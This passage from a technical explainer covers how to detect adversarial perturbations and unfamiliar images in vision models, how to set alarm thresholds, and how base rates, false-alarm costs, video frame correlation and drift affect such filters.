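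BEYOND, a 2024 detector, compares altered copies of an image using a separate image encoder. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, it had an AUC of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, and 0.95 to 0.98 on ImageNet. The encoder has almost 12 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the small CIFAR-10 classifier that BEYOND protected.

### Measuring distance from clean images

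A detector can also compare the model's internal features with those of clean training images. The simplest comparison is with the average for each label, but some features naturally vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = min over labels c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features for the new image, μ_c is the average list for label c, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the features vary together in clean images. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's difference from its average for label c by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

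Suppose two features of clean cat images have averages of 10 and 5, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with features of 14 and 5 has a distance of (4 ÷ 2)² = 4. An image with features of 10 and 7 has a distance of (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16. The second image is closer to the average in absolute terms but much more unusual, because the second feature varies much less among clean cat images.

A single average works poorly for a label such as "chair", which covers objects that look very different. A nearest-neighbour detector instead stores the features of many clean images and scores a new image by its distance to, for example, the tenth-closest stored one. Unusual chairs cause fewer false alarms as long as the collection includes a few similar chairs. Storing 1,024 features for each of 40,000 images takes about 41 million numbers, almost 24 times the number of parameters in the small CIFAR-10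 classifier.

Nearest-neighbour detectors have a mixed record on faint perturbations. Yun and colleagues report results for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a 2018 method, against two standard attacks. FGSM calculates the perturbation in one step, and PGD refines it over many. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUC was 0.62 for FGSM and 0.51 for PGD, which is close to guessing. On ImageNet, it was 0.89 and 0.78. The weak results are probably because a successful attack moves the image's features towards those of the wrong label, where they have many close neighbours.

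Training a detector on examples of attacks helps if they include the kind of attack it will face. A 2021 method that builds a graph of neighbouring images detected PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.91 when its training data included PGD, and 0.63 when it did not. Yun and colleagues' detector needs only clean images for training.

### Looking for disagreement between layers

A vision model processes an image in a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Yun and colleagues suggest that a faint perturbation has little effect in most layers but grows sharply in a few. They measure the growth as:

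A(k) = d(k + 1) ÷ d(k)

Here d(k) is the average squared difference between the clean and altered images' features in layer k. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the growth exceeded the normal range somewhere in the model for 87.5% of attacked images, but only 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as cropping or random noise. For attacked images, the largest jump accounted for about 70% of the total growth on average.

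A filter in operation has no clean version of an incoming image, so it can't calculate this growth. The detector uses two substitutes. For the first, small auxiliary networks learn from clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last one. If a perturbation has changed the last layer much more than an earlier one, the reconstruction of the earlier layer will be poor. The recovery score is:

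recovery score = (log n − H) × log(average error)

Here n is the number of reconstructed layers, and H is the entropy of their errors, converted into shares that add up to 1. The first factor is 0 if all layers have the same error and grows as the error concentrates in one layer. If four layers each have an error of 2, the score is 0. If their errors are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is still 2, but the score is 0.78.

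The reconstruction doesn't cover the model's final answer, so the second substitute tests how stable that is. The detector applies up to six mild transformations, which it has learned from clean images, and calculates:

stability score = average of log(uncertainty × change in answer ÷ change in features)

The score is high if the answer was already uncertain and changes a lot when the features change only slightly. The detector then expresses both scores in standard deviations from the typical value for clean images, squares them and adds the squares. If the two scores were independent, a threshold of about 6 would flag 5% of clean images. In practice, Yun and colleagues set the threshold using held-out clean images.

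The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attackers who didn't know about the detector and could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The last row shows the share of all clean images that the model labelled correctly and the detector did not flag. Without the detector, the model labels 92.5% of clean images correctly.

| | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
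| Detection rate, FGSM | 84.8% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| Detection rate, PGD | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Detection rate, CW (seeks the smallest effective change) | 90.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Detection rate, AutoAttack (a combination of attacks) | 88.9% | 89.9% | 91.9% |
| Clean images labelled correctly and passed | 89% | 85% | 72% |

Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 10% catches about 9 more of every 100 FGSM images but only about one more of every 100 AutoAttack images. An operator worried about attacks like AutoAttack would gain almost nothing from the extra alarms. A threshold with 1% false alarms caught 57.7% of FGSM images in a separate test, compared with 86.8% at 5%.

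The AutoAttack figures in the table also conflict with the main results of Yun and colleagues, who report an AUC of 0.9999 for that attack. In the table's tests, the detector missed 6% of AutoAttack images even when it flagged half of all clean ones, so its AUC cannot have been above 0.97. The two tests must have differed in some way, and an operator would be wise to plan with the lower figure.

The detector does more than recognise noise. When Yun and colleagues added random noise to clean images, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 5% for noise of up to 8 steps, the same limit as in the attacks, and rose to 17.5% at 32 steps. The detector performed worse on a vision transformer, with AUCs for PGD of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. It must also be fitted separately to each model it protects.

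### Training a second model to check the label

The detectors described so far look for side effects of an attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, instead train a second network, the verifier, to check whether the image supports the original model's label. They reason that an attacker who knows a fixed score can design images that score low, so the detector should be trained on images designed to get past it.

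The verifier starts as a copy of the original model and is then trained while the original stays unchanged. Each training step creates images that make the original model choose a wrong label and also challenge the current verifier. These images are also designed to produce internal activity typical of the wrong label. To define this typical activity, Vashagh and Razavi-Far record an "activation signature" for each label, made up of as many as 256 internal values that best distinguish clean images with that label from attacked images that the model assigns to it.

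The verifier learns to give the difficult images their original labels by minimising:

L = L(clean) + 1.5 × L(difficult) + 0.5 × D

L(clean) and L(difficult) are large when the verifier mislabels clean and difficult images, respectively. D measures how much the verifier's probabilities for clean images differ from the original model's. Without D, the verifier could learn to handle attacks well but disagree with the original model on clean images, which would cause false alarms.

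In operation, the filter no longer needs the signatures. It runs both models once and calculates:

score = 1 − the verifier's probability for the label chosen by the original model

If the original model classifies an image as "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If an attack makes the original model classify a cat as "dog" but the verifier gives "dog" a probability of only 0.05, the score is 0.95.

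Using the probability allows the filter to pass an image when the verifier rates another label as only slightly more likely. Flagging every image on which the two models choose different labels would cause false alarms on at least 7.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, because the original model was 93.4% accurate on them and the verifier only 85.7%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also set a separate threshold for each label, because the verifier may be less certain about cats than about ships. They aimed to flag 5% of clean images with each threshold, and the actual false-alarm rates were 5.1% to 5.6% on three datasets.

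The verifier was tested only against attackers who target it, so there are no detection rates to compare with those in the table above. The signatures were the less important part of the design. Leaving them out generally improved detection but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

The most common scores for unfamiliar images use the model's raw outputs, one number for each label, before it turns them into probabilities. The softmax function makes this conversion:

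pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw output for label i. The maximum-softmax score uses the highest of these probabilities, on the assumption that a model is less confident about things it has never seen. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with abnormality. The energy score uses the overall size of the outputs:

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Strong outputs give a very negative energy, and weak outputs give a higher one, which suggests that the model has found little it recognises.

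Suppose a model has only three classes, cat, dog and fox, and its raw outputs for a photograph of a cat are 9, 6 and 4. The exponentials are about 8,103, 403 and 55, which add up to 8,561. The highest probability is 8,103 ÷ 8,561 = 0.95, and the energy is −log(8,561) = −9.05. The table compares these values with those for two images of things outside the three classes.

| Image | Raw outputs (cat, dog, fox) | Highest probability | Softmax score | Energy score |
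|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9, 6, 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −9.05 |
| Teapot | 3, 0, −2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| Raccoon | 3, 2.5, 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −3.68 |

The softmax score flags the raccoon as unfamiliar, because it resembles all three animals, but misses the teapot. The teapot's outputs are each 6 lower than the cat's, and softmax depends only on the differences between an image's outputs, so the two images get the same score. An energy threshold of −5 would flag both unfamiliar images. However, a cat in thick fog might also produce weak outputs, so the energy score could raise a false alarm even when the model classifies the cat correctly.

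Feature-distance scores work the same way for unfamiliar images as for faint perturbations. The detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest stored images, and flags images that are far from everything in the training data.

### Results on a standard benchmark

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark for these scores. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods on four collections of familiar images. They divided the unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which are hard to tell apart from familiar images, and "far" ones, which are easier. For a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the near images include 5,879 hand-selected photographs and 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories. The far images include plants and animals from a nature website and close-ups of textures.

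The table gives AUCs for detectors that leave the trained model unchanged. The ImageNet results are for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
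| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH, which simplifies the model's internal activity before calculating a score, was the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best in every test, so an operator has to compare several on images from the intended use. The gap between near and far images on ImageNet exists partly because the researchers sorted those image sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect.

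The benchmark also measures the false-alarm rate at the threshold where a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images, which researchers write as FPR@95. "Positive" means unfamiliar here, so this is a genuine false-alarm rate, unlike the figure with the same name in the remote sensing study described earlier. Zhang and colleagues publish these rates in an online table and concentrate on AUC in the paper. An AUC does set a lower limit on the rate:

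false-alarm rate at 95% detection ≥ 1 − AUC ÷ 0.95

This holds because the ROC curve is at least 0.95 to the right of that point, and the area under this part can't exceed the AUC. For ASH on near ImageNet images, the limit is 18%.

The real rate is probably much higher. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.782 would mean about 71% false alarms at 95% detection. At 5% false alarms, the detector would catch about 29% of unfamiliar images. For far images, with an AUC of 0.957, it would cause about 21% false alarms at 95% detection and catch about 79% at 5% false alarms. A detector can therefore be useful for detecting a texture uploaded to an animal classifier but too unreliable to detect every new species.

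Retraining the vision model on altered images can improve these results a little. When the ImageNet model was trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, the AUC of ASH on near images rose from 0.782 to 0.822. The supplement to *RankOOD* (2026) compares a newer method with 35 others on near and far images.

### One detector or two

A low unfamiliarity score is poor evidence that an image is clean. An attacker who wants the model to choose a particular wrong label usually raises the raw output for that label. If an attack on the raccoon image raises the output for "fox" from 2 to 12, the highest probability becomes almost 1 and the energy falls to −12. The image now looks more typical than the genuine cat on both scores. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that when attackers targeted the softmax and energy scores, this happened almost every time, with AUCs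 of 0.01 to 0.09.

Harmless changes can cause false alarms. A cheaper camera, the first snow of the year or new product packaging may produce features that the model has rarely seen. OpenOOD has a "full-spectrum" test for this, in which blurred, noisy and restyled images of known objects count as familiar. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as a significant challenge for all the methods they tried, because a detector has to ignore changes in style and react only to new content.

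Detectors for faint perturbations have this problem too. Yun and colleagues set their detector to flag 5% of clean images, then changed the images in ways that an ordinary camera might. The false-alarm rate hardly changed when they adjusted the brightness or contrast, and blurring raised it only to 6.5%. Noise raised it to 35% and pixelation to 79%, but these rates fell when they set a new threshold on images with the same change.

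These errors are a good reason to run separate detectors for attacks and unfamiliar images if a system needs to find both. The detectors can share one run of the vision model, and the energy score adds almost no computation. The filter should not average their scores. Suppose an attacked image is 3 standard deviations above normal on the attack score but 2 below normal on the unfamiliarity score, because the attack has made the model very confident. The average is 0.5, which would probably pass, but a threshold of 2 on the attack score would catch the image.

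Two detectors have to share the operator's limit on false alarms. Suppose the limit is 5% of clean images. If the unfamiliarity detector accounts for 4 percentage points, the attack detector has to work at 1%, where the detector of Yun and colleagues caught 58% of FGSM images instead of 87%. A service that receives only passport photographs in a fixed format might reasonably reserve the whole limit for the attack detector. An online marketplace, where new products arrive every day, would get many alarms from harmless new images and should know which detector raised each one.

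## Setting the alarm threshold

An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean images has to find the threshold score that produces this rate. This takes only clean images, so the operator can do it before anyone has attacked the system. Deciding whether 1% is a sensible limit is harder, because that depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Ranking the scores of clean images

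The operator collects clean images from the deployment, runs the detector on them and sorts the scores. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile. With 10,000 images, that is any value between the 100th and 101st highest scores. The images should come from the same cameras, sites and times of day as the real traffic, because a detector may score photographs from a public collection quite differently.

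Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, use this percentile rule in Neo, a filter for companies whose vision model has been stolen. The company replaces the stolen model with a new version trained slightly differently. Images that an attacker designs on the stolen model fit that model too closely, so the new version is usually less sure of the wrong label. The score measures this gap:

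score = −ln(new model's probability) + ln(stolen model's probability)

Both probabilities are for the label that the new model chose. If the new model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.40 and the stolen model gives it 0.99, the score is 0.92 − 0.01 = 0.91. For a clean image with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92, the score is about 0.02. If several models have been stolen, Neo compares the new model with each of them and uses the largest score.

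With the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, Neo caught at least 99.3% of attacks in every test that involved one stolen model. At the 99th percentile, it still caught at least 98.9%, so cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% barely reduced detection. The choice matters more when attackers have several stolen models. Neo could withstand about four thefts before more than 20% of attacks succeeded if it allowed no false alarms, and about seven if it allowed them on 4% of clean images.

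Calibration images collected from real traffic may include attacks. A few among 10,000 images hardly affect the threshold when the false-alarm limit is 1%. But an operator who wants one false alarm in 100,000 and calibrates on 300,000 images will set the threshold just below the three highest scores. If those three scores come from unnoticed attacks, the threshold could be too high. The operator should therefore inspect the highest-scoring images and remove any attacks. Clean images that look odd should stay, because similar ones will arrive later and the threshold has to account for the false alarms they cause.

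### How many clean images are enough

Suppose a filter flags none of n independent clean images. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no alarms is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test on n normal inputs raises no alarms, we can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 3/n. This approximation comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the probability of no alarms at false-alarm rate p, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

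| Highest false-alarm rate claimed | Clean images needed, with no alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If one false alarm occurs during the test, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 470,000 images. The operator should test on separate images, because the threshold already fits the images used to set it.

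The images also have to be independent, which is difficult with video. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in less than three hours, but they all show the same street in similar light. If none of them causes an alarm, the operator has learned little about rain, darkness or other streets. A few frames from each of many days and places make a better sample.

Small collections also make the percentile uncertain. A 1% threshold based on 500 clean images depends on five scores, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2.3%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

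### Why most flags are false when attacks are rare

The example filter in the first section caught 96% of attacks and flagged 3% of clean images. In a test where half the images were attacked, 97% of its flags were correct. Suppose instead that a service receives 1,000,000 images a day, of which 10 are attacked. The filter catches 9.6 attacks a day on average but flags 3% of the 999,990 clean images, or about 30,000, so roughly one flag in 3,100 is a real attack.

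In general, for a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

precision = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The next table shows how precision would change if the operator could lower the false-alarm rate without losing any detection, which is rarely possible.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 9.6 | 1 in 3,100 |
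| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.6 | 1 in 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.6 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.6 | about half |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting 10 records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every break-in and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%.

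Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be. Raising the detection rate from 96% to 100% adds very little precision, whereas a false-alarm rate of 3% could in principle fall by a factor of thousands. He also warned that people stop trusting alarms that are usually wrong. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, he thought even one false alarm for every real one would probably be too many.

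An image that passes the filter is very unlikely to be an attack, mostly because attacks are rare to begin with. In the example, about 970,000 images pass each day, and on average 0.4 of them are attacks, or one in 2.4 million. Even with no filter, only one image in 100,000 would be an attack.

Trying to catch every altered image can greatly increase false alarms. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) discusses software that compares photographs on phones with known illegal images. It cites a study in which researchers could make 99.9% of images undetectable with changes people would hardly notice. A detector sensitive enough to catch the altered versions would flag so many more images that people could not review them all.

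### How often attacks happen and succeed

The precision calculation needs a base rate, but good measurements are scarce. One of the few large counts comes from content moderation. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched 4,042,698 images from popular posts on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, for sexually explicit advertisements altered to evade automatic detectors. Their tool found 4,353, or about 1 in 930 images overall, with about 1 in 1,100 on Tieba and 1 in 240 on Weibo. The rate would probably be lower in a random sample of uploads, since these advertisers seek out popular posts.

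The advertisers used crude methods such as noise, blurring, rotation and covering parts of the picture. Yuan and colleagues looked for faint perturbations among the images and found none. To check that their tool could detect them, they made 200 such images with a standard attack, and the tool caught 196. Attackers may have changed their methods since then, but these results suggest that the base rate for faint perturbations was far lower than the rate for altered images in general.

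Evidence from other areas of security is similar. The attackers in the phishing-page study from the first section used crude methods, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that none used an existing academic attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an earlier conclusion that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker evading a network intrusion detector by using gradients, the calculations behind most laboratory attacks. Both findings could partly reflect how hard such attacks are to notice.

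Base rates also change over time, because attackers work in campaigns. The largest campaign Yuan and colleagues found used 1,325 altered images over three months, and 1,238 were variants of a single picture. In a separate case, accounts posted the same image 4,171 times. A service could go for weeks with almost no attacks and then receive hundreds in a day.

None of these studies measures how often adversarial patches appear on real roads. The evidence from real roads is about whether patches work when someone uses them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader test and found that success was rare.

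Without special access to the cars' software, Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide a traffic sign from a vision model. They prepared each attack on two public models and tried it on stop signs and 25 mph signs with four recent car models. Not every car could read both signs, so this gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car. In 28 of them, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

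The published success rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never succeeded against these cars, while the two successful combinations used attacks with published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. Three runs per combination are too few for a precise estimate, since three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The tests also took place in sunshine on a car park roof, at 5 miles per hour. Both *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) and *AdvScene* (2026) describe real-world evaluation of patches as limited.

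Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had recognised it. A sign seen for one second was still in memory a minute later, and the cars cleared it only after driving past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds only 35% of the time.

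The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments would succeed 65% of the time. But memory cannot be the only reason the attacks failed, since all six attacks on the car without it also failed.

An operator should therefore do the calculation with several base rates. For the example filter, one flag in 32 would be a real attack at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but only one in about 310,000 would be at 1 in 10 million. The operator can't tell which case applies by counting flags, because 10 attacks among 1,000,000 images raise the share flagged only from 3.000% to 3.001%, and ordinary day-to-day variation is much larger than that.

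### Weighing false alarms against misses

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma when attackers are rare. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. If the operator can estimate the base rate of attacks and the cost of each type of error, a simple rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

Consider all images with a particular score s. Let P(s | attack) be the probability that an attacked image gets this score, and P(s | clean) the probability that a clean one does. If the filter passes these images, the expected cost comes from the attacks among them. If it flags them, the cost comes from the clean ones. The filter should flag them when the first cost is greater:

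b × P(s | attack) × cost of a miss > (1 − b) × P(s | clean) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging gives:

P(s | attack) ÷ P(s | clean) > (1 − b) × cost of a false alarm ÷ (b × cost of a miss)

The left side is how many times more likely the score is for an attack than for a clean image. If 1 in 100,000 images is an attack and a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right side is 99,999 ÷ 10,000, or about 10. An image whose score is 10 times more likely for an attack has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one, but flagging it is worthwhile because a miss is so much more harmful than a false alarm.

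Suppose the scores of clean images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of attacked images follow the same curve centered on 3. The table shows the best thresholds for a service that receives 1,000,000 images and 10 attacks a day.

| A miss costs as much as | Required factor | Threshold | False alarms a day | Attacks caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 1,000 | 3.80 | 70 | 2.1 |
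| 1,000 false alarms | 100 | 3.04 | 1,200 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 10 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 false alarms | 1 | 1.50 | 66,800 | 9.3 |

Moving from the second row to the third catches about 2.8 more attacks a day but adds 10,500 false alarms, or around 3,700 for each extra attack caught. Moving to the last row adds more than 33,000 false alarms for each extra attack caught. An operator who considers this too many needs a better detector, because no threshold on this one gives fewer false alarms at the same detection rate.

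Operators rarely know the exact shape of the two score distributions, but they can apply the rule to measured error rates. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the gain in the detection rate, divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate, exceeds the required factor. The detector by Yun and colleagues, described in the previous section, caught 57.7% of FGSM attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 86.8% at 5%. Detection rises by 29.1 percentage points and false alarms by 4, a ratio of about 7. If the required factor is 10, the operator should keep the false-alarm rate nearer 1%, even though the detector would then miss over 40% of these attacks.

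The rule assumes that a flag prevents the harm and that a missed attack causes it. If only one missed attack in 15 misleads the system, as in the traffic-sign tests, a miss does one-fifteenth as much harm on average. The required factor then rises from 10 to 150, provided that the base rate counts attempts rather than successful attacks. Relying on this figure for a particular car would be unwise, because two of the attacks worked every time on one of the four cars.

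A single threshold works only if an input with a higher score is always more likely to be an attack. Some attacks make the model unusually confident, which can produce abnormally low scores. In that case, the filter should flag both very high and very low scores or use another detector.

The required factor is almost exactly inversely proportional to the base rate. If attacks are 100 times more common than the operator thought, the factor should be 100 times lower. When the base rate is this uncertain, it may be more practical to start from the number of false alarms the service can handle, then check what cost ratio that implies. For example, if an operator using the detector in the table sets a limit of 1,200 false alarms a day, they are treating a miss as about 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm. If a miss could injure someone, that ratio is probably too low. A service can also use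 different thresholds for different purposes, such as a lower one for identity checks than for profile pictures.

### Combining detectors

A filter with two detectors can flag an image if either raises an alarm, or only if both do. Let f₁ and f₂ be their false-alarm rates and m₁ and m₂ their miss rates. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
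|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | m₁ × m₂ |
| Both | f₁ × f₂ | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) |

Detectors that look for similar things tend to make errors on the same images, so the real rates can be quite different from those for independent errors. The next table uses two detectors that each flag 3% of clean images and miss 4% of attacks. It gives the rates for independent errors, followed by the full range possible if the errors are related.

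| Rule | False-alarm rate | Possible range | Miss rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 5.9% | 3% to 6% | 0.16% | 0% to 4% |
| Both | 0.09% | 0% to 3% | 7.8% | 4% to 8% |

If two detectors make independent errors on 1,000,000 images a day, flagging an image when either detector fires produces about 59,000 false alarms and catches almost all 10 attacks. Requiring both to fire produces about 900 false alarms and catches 9.2 attacks on average, which looks far better when attacks are this rare. But if the detectors always flag the same clean images, requiring both removes no false alarms.

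Different detectors can miss many of the same images, which limits the benefit of combining them. Yuan and colleagues ran four commercial and open detectors of explicit content on the collection of altered advertisements, and each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images. An "either" rule, which flags an image if any of the four detectors does, would have caught 64.4%. That is a clear improvement on any single detector but well below the about 81% expected if their misses had been independent. The collection includes only images that evaded at least one of the four, so these are not general detection rates.

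The certified filters described earlier apply an "either" rule to all the masked copies of an image. In the ImageNet test with 36 masks, plain agreement caused false alarms on 16% of the clean images that the model classified correctly. If the masks caused errors independently, an error rate of about 0.5% per mask would produce that rate of false alarms.

An operator can measure a combined filter's false-alarm rate without assuming that its detectors are independent, by running the whole filter on the collected clean images and counting how many it flags. The operator can then adjust the individual thresholds until that rate reaches the limit. This also makes comparisons fair, because an "either" rule with a 1% false-alarm rate should be compared with a single detector at 1%, not 0.5%. Estimating the combined detection rate still requires attacked images, and an attacker who designs images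 to evade one detector may also evade a similar one.

### Alarms in video

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 a minute, so a filter with a false-alarm rate of 3% per frame raises 54 false alarms a minute on average. A natural solution is to raise an alarm only after the filter flags several frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.03³, or 2.7 in 100,000, which is about one false alarm every 21 minutes. Requiring five in a row would reduce this to about one every 16 days.

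However, successive frames are nearly identical, so a striped coat that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the frame after a false alarm has a 95% chance of being flagged too. False alarms then occur in runs averaging 20 frames, and the 54 flagged frames a minute form about 2.7 runs.

| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms if frames are independent | False alarms with runs of 20 frames on average |
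|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 a minute | 2.7 runs a minute |
| 3 | 1 every 21 minutes | 2.4 a minute |
| 5 | 1 every 16 days | 2.2 a minute |
| 30 | practically never | 0.6 a minute |
| 90 | practically never | 1 every 36 minutes |

Most of the improvement in the last column comes from treating each run as one alarm, which causes no delay. Waiting for three or five frames removes few of the remaining alarms. Waiting for 90 removes most of them but takes three seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres. The actual correlation between frames depends on the scene and the camera's movement, so an operator should measure how long false alarms last in recorded video before choosing a rule.

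The waiting rule can also cause misses, because a patch may be clearly visible in only a few frames, or one unflagged frame may interrupt a run. Even a short wait can delay the alarm too long in systems that store what they detect. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested stored a sign after a one-second view, so a false sign could enter the memory before a 30-frame rule raised the alarm. In such cars, the filter should either check frames before the car stores a sign or be able to delete the stored sign when the alarm comes.

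### When clean images change

A threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only as long as clean images resemble those used to set it. Clean images can get higher abnormality scores if a new lens changes sharpness and colour, if snow, low sun or bare trees change how familiar streets look, or if a second site has patterned walls that the first one lacked.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to shifts in clean scores. If clean scores follow a bell curve and all rise by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would produce about 9%, while one set for 1 in 100,000 would produce about 55 in 100,000. A change of camera could shift the scores and cost an operator the benefit of having collected 300,000 clean images.

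A change of setting can also expose a weakness that did not appear in earlier tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several patch defences on images taken with a phone. PAD, which removes suspicious regions from the image, had done well in digital tests, but many other defences outperformed it on the phone images. It could still find the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused errors in the object detection model. The attack was also weaker in brighter light and at greater distances, so a new site can change how much harm a missed attack does.

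The operator can detect drift by monitoring the share of images that the filter flags. Since attacks are usually rare, this share nearly equals the false-alarm rate. A service that receives 1,000,000 images a day and normally flags 3% should expect about 30,000 flags, with random variation of a few hundred. If it flags 31,000 one day, something has almost certainly changed. A site with 1,000 images a day and a 1% rate expects only 10 flags, and 20 or more should occur by chance less than once in 200 days. At very low false-alarm rates, there are too few flags to monitor, so the operator should also watch the median and upper percentiles of the scores.

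These figures are most useful when the operator keeps them separately for each camera and site. If one camera in a hundred is faulty, the detector could flag 50% of its images while the overall rate rises by only about half a percentage point. A fall in scores also matters. It reduces false alarms, but if the scores of attacked images have fallen too, the old threshold will miss more attacks.

A sudden rise in flags can also mean that an attack campaign has begun, so someone should look at a sample of the flagged images before changing the threshold. Automatically recalibrating on all recent traffic is risky because it would treat a flood of attacks as normal and raise the threshold. Axelsson describes the same weakness in self-learning intrusion detectors, which an attacker can gradually train to accept illegitimate activity.

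If the flagged images are clean, the operator repeats the percentile procedure with new images from the changed setting. The old images may still be useful if the old conditions return. A single threshold for the whole year can flag 0.1% of clean images in summer and 1.9% in winter while averaging 1%, so separate thresholds for each season or camera may work better. The operator should also recalibrate after any change to the vision model or detector. Shan and colleagues recalculate Neo's threshold each time they add a stolen model to the comparison, although they find it usually changes little.

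Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the bell-curve example with attacked images centred on 3, a threshold set for 1% false alarms catches about 75% of attacks. If clean scores rise by one standard deviation and attack scores stay the same, the threshold that restores 1% false alarms catches only about 37% of attacks. The operator should therefore repeat the attack tests after each recalibration. If detection has fallen this far, retraining the detector or fixing the camera may be a better response than raising the threshold.

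## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

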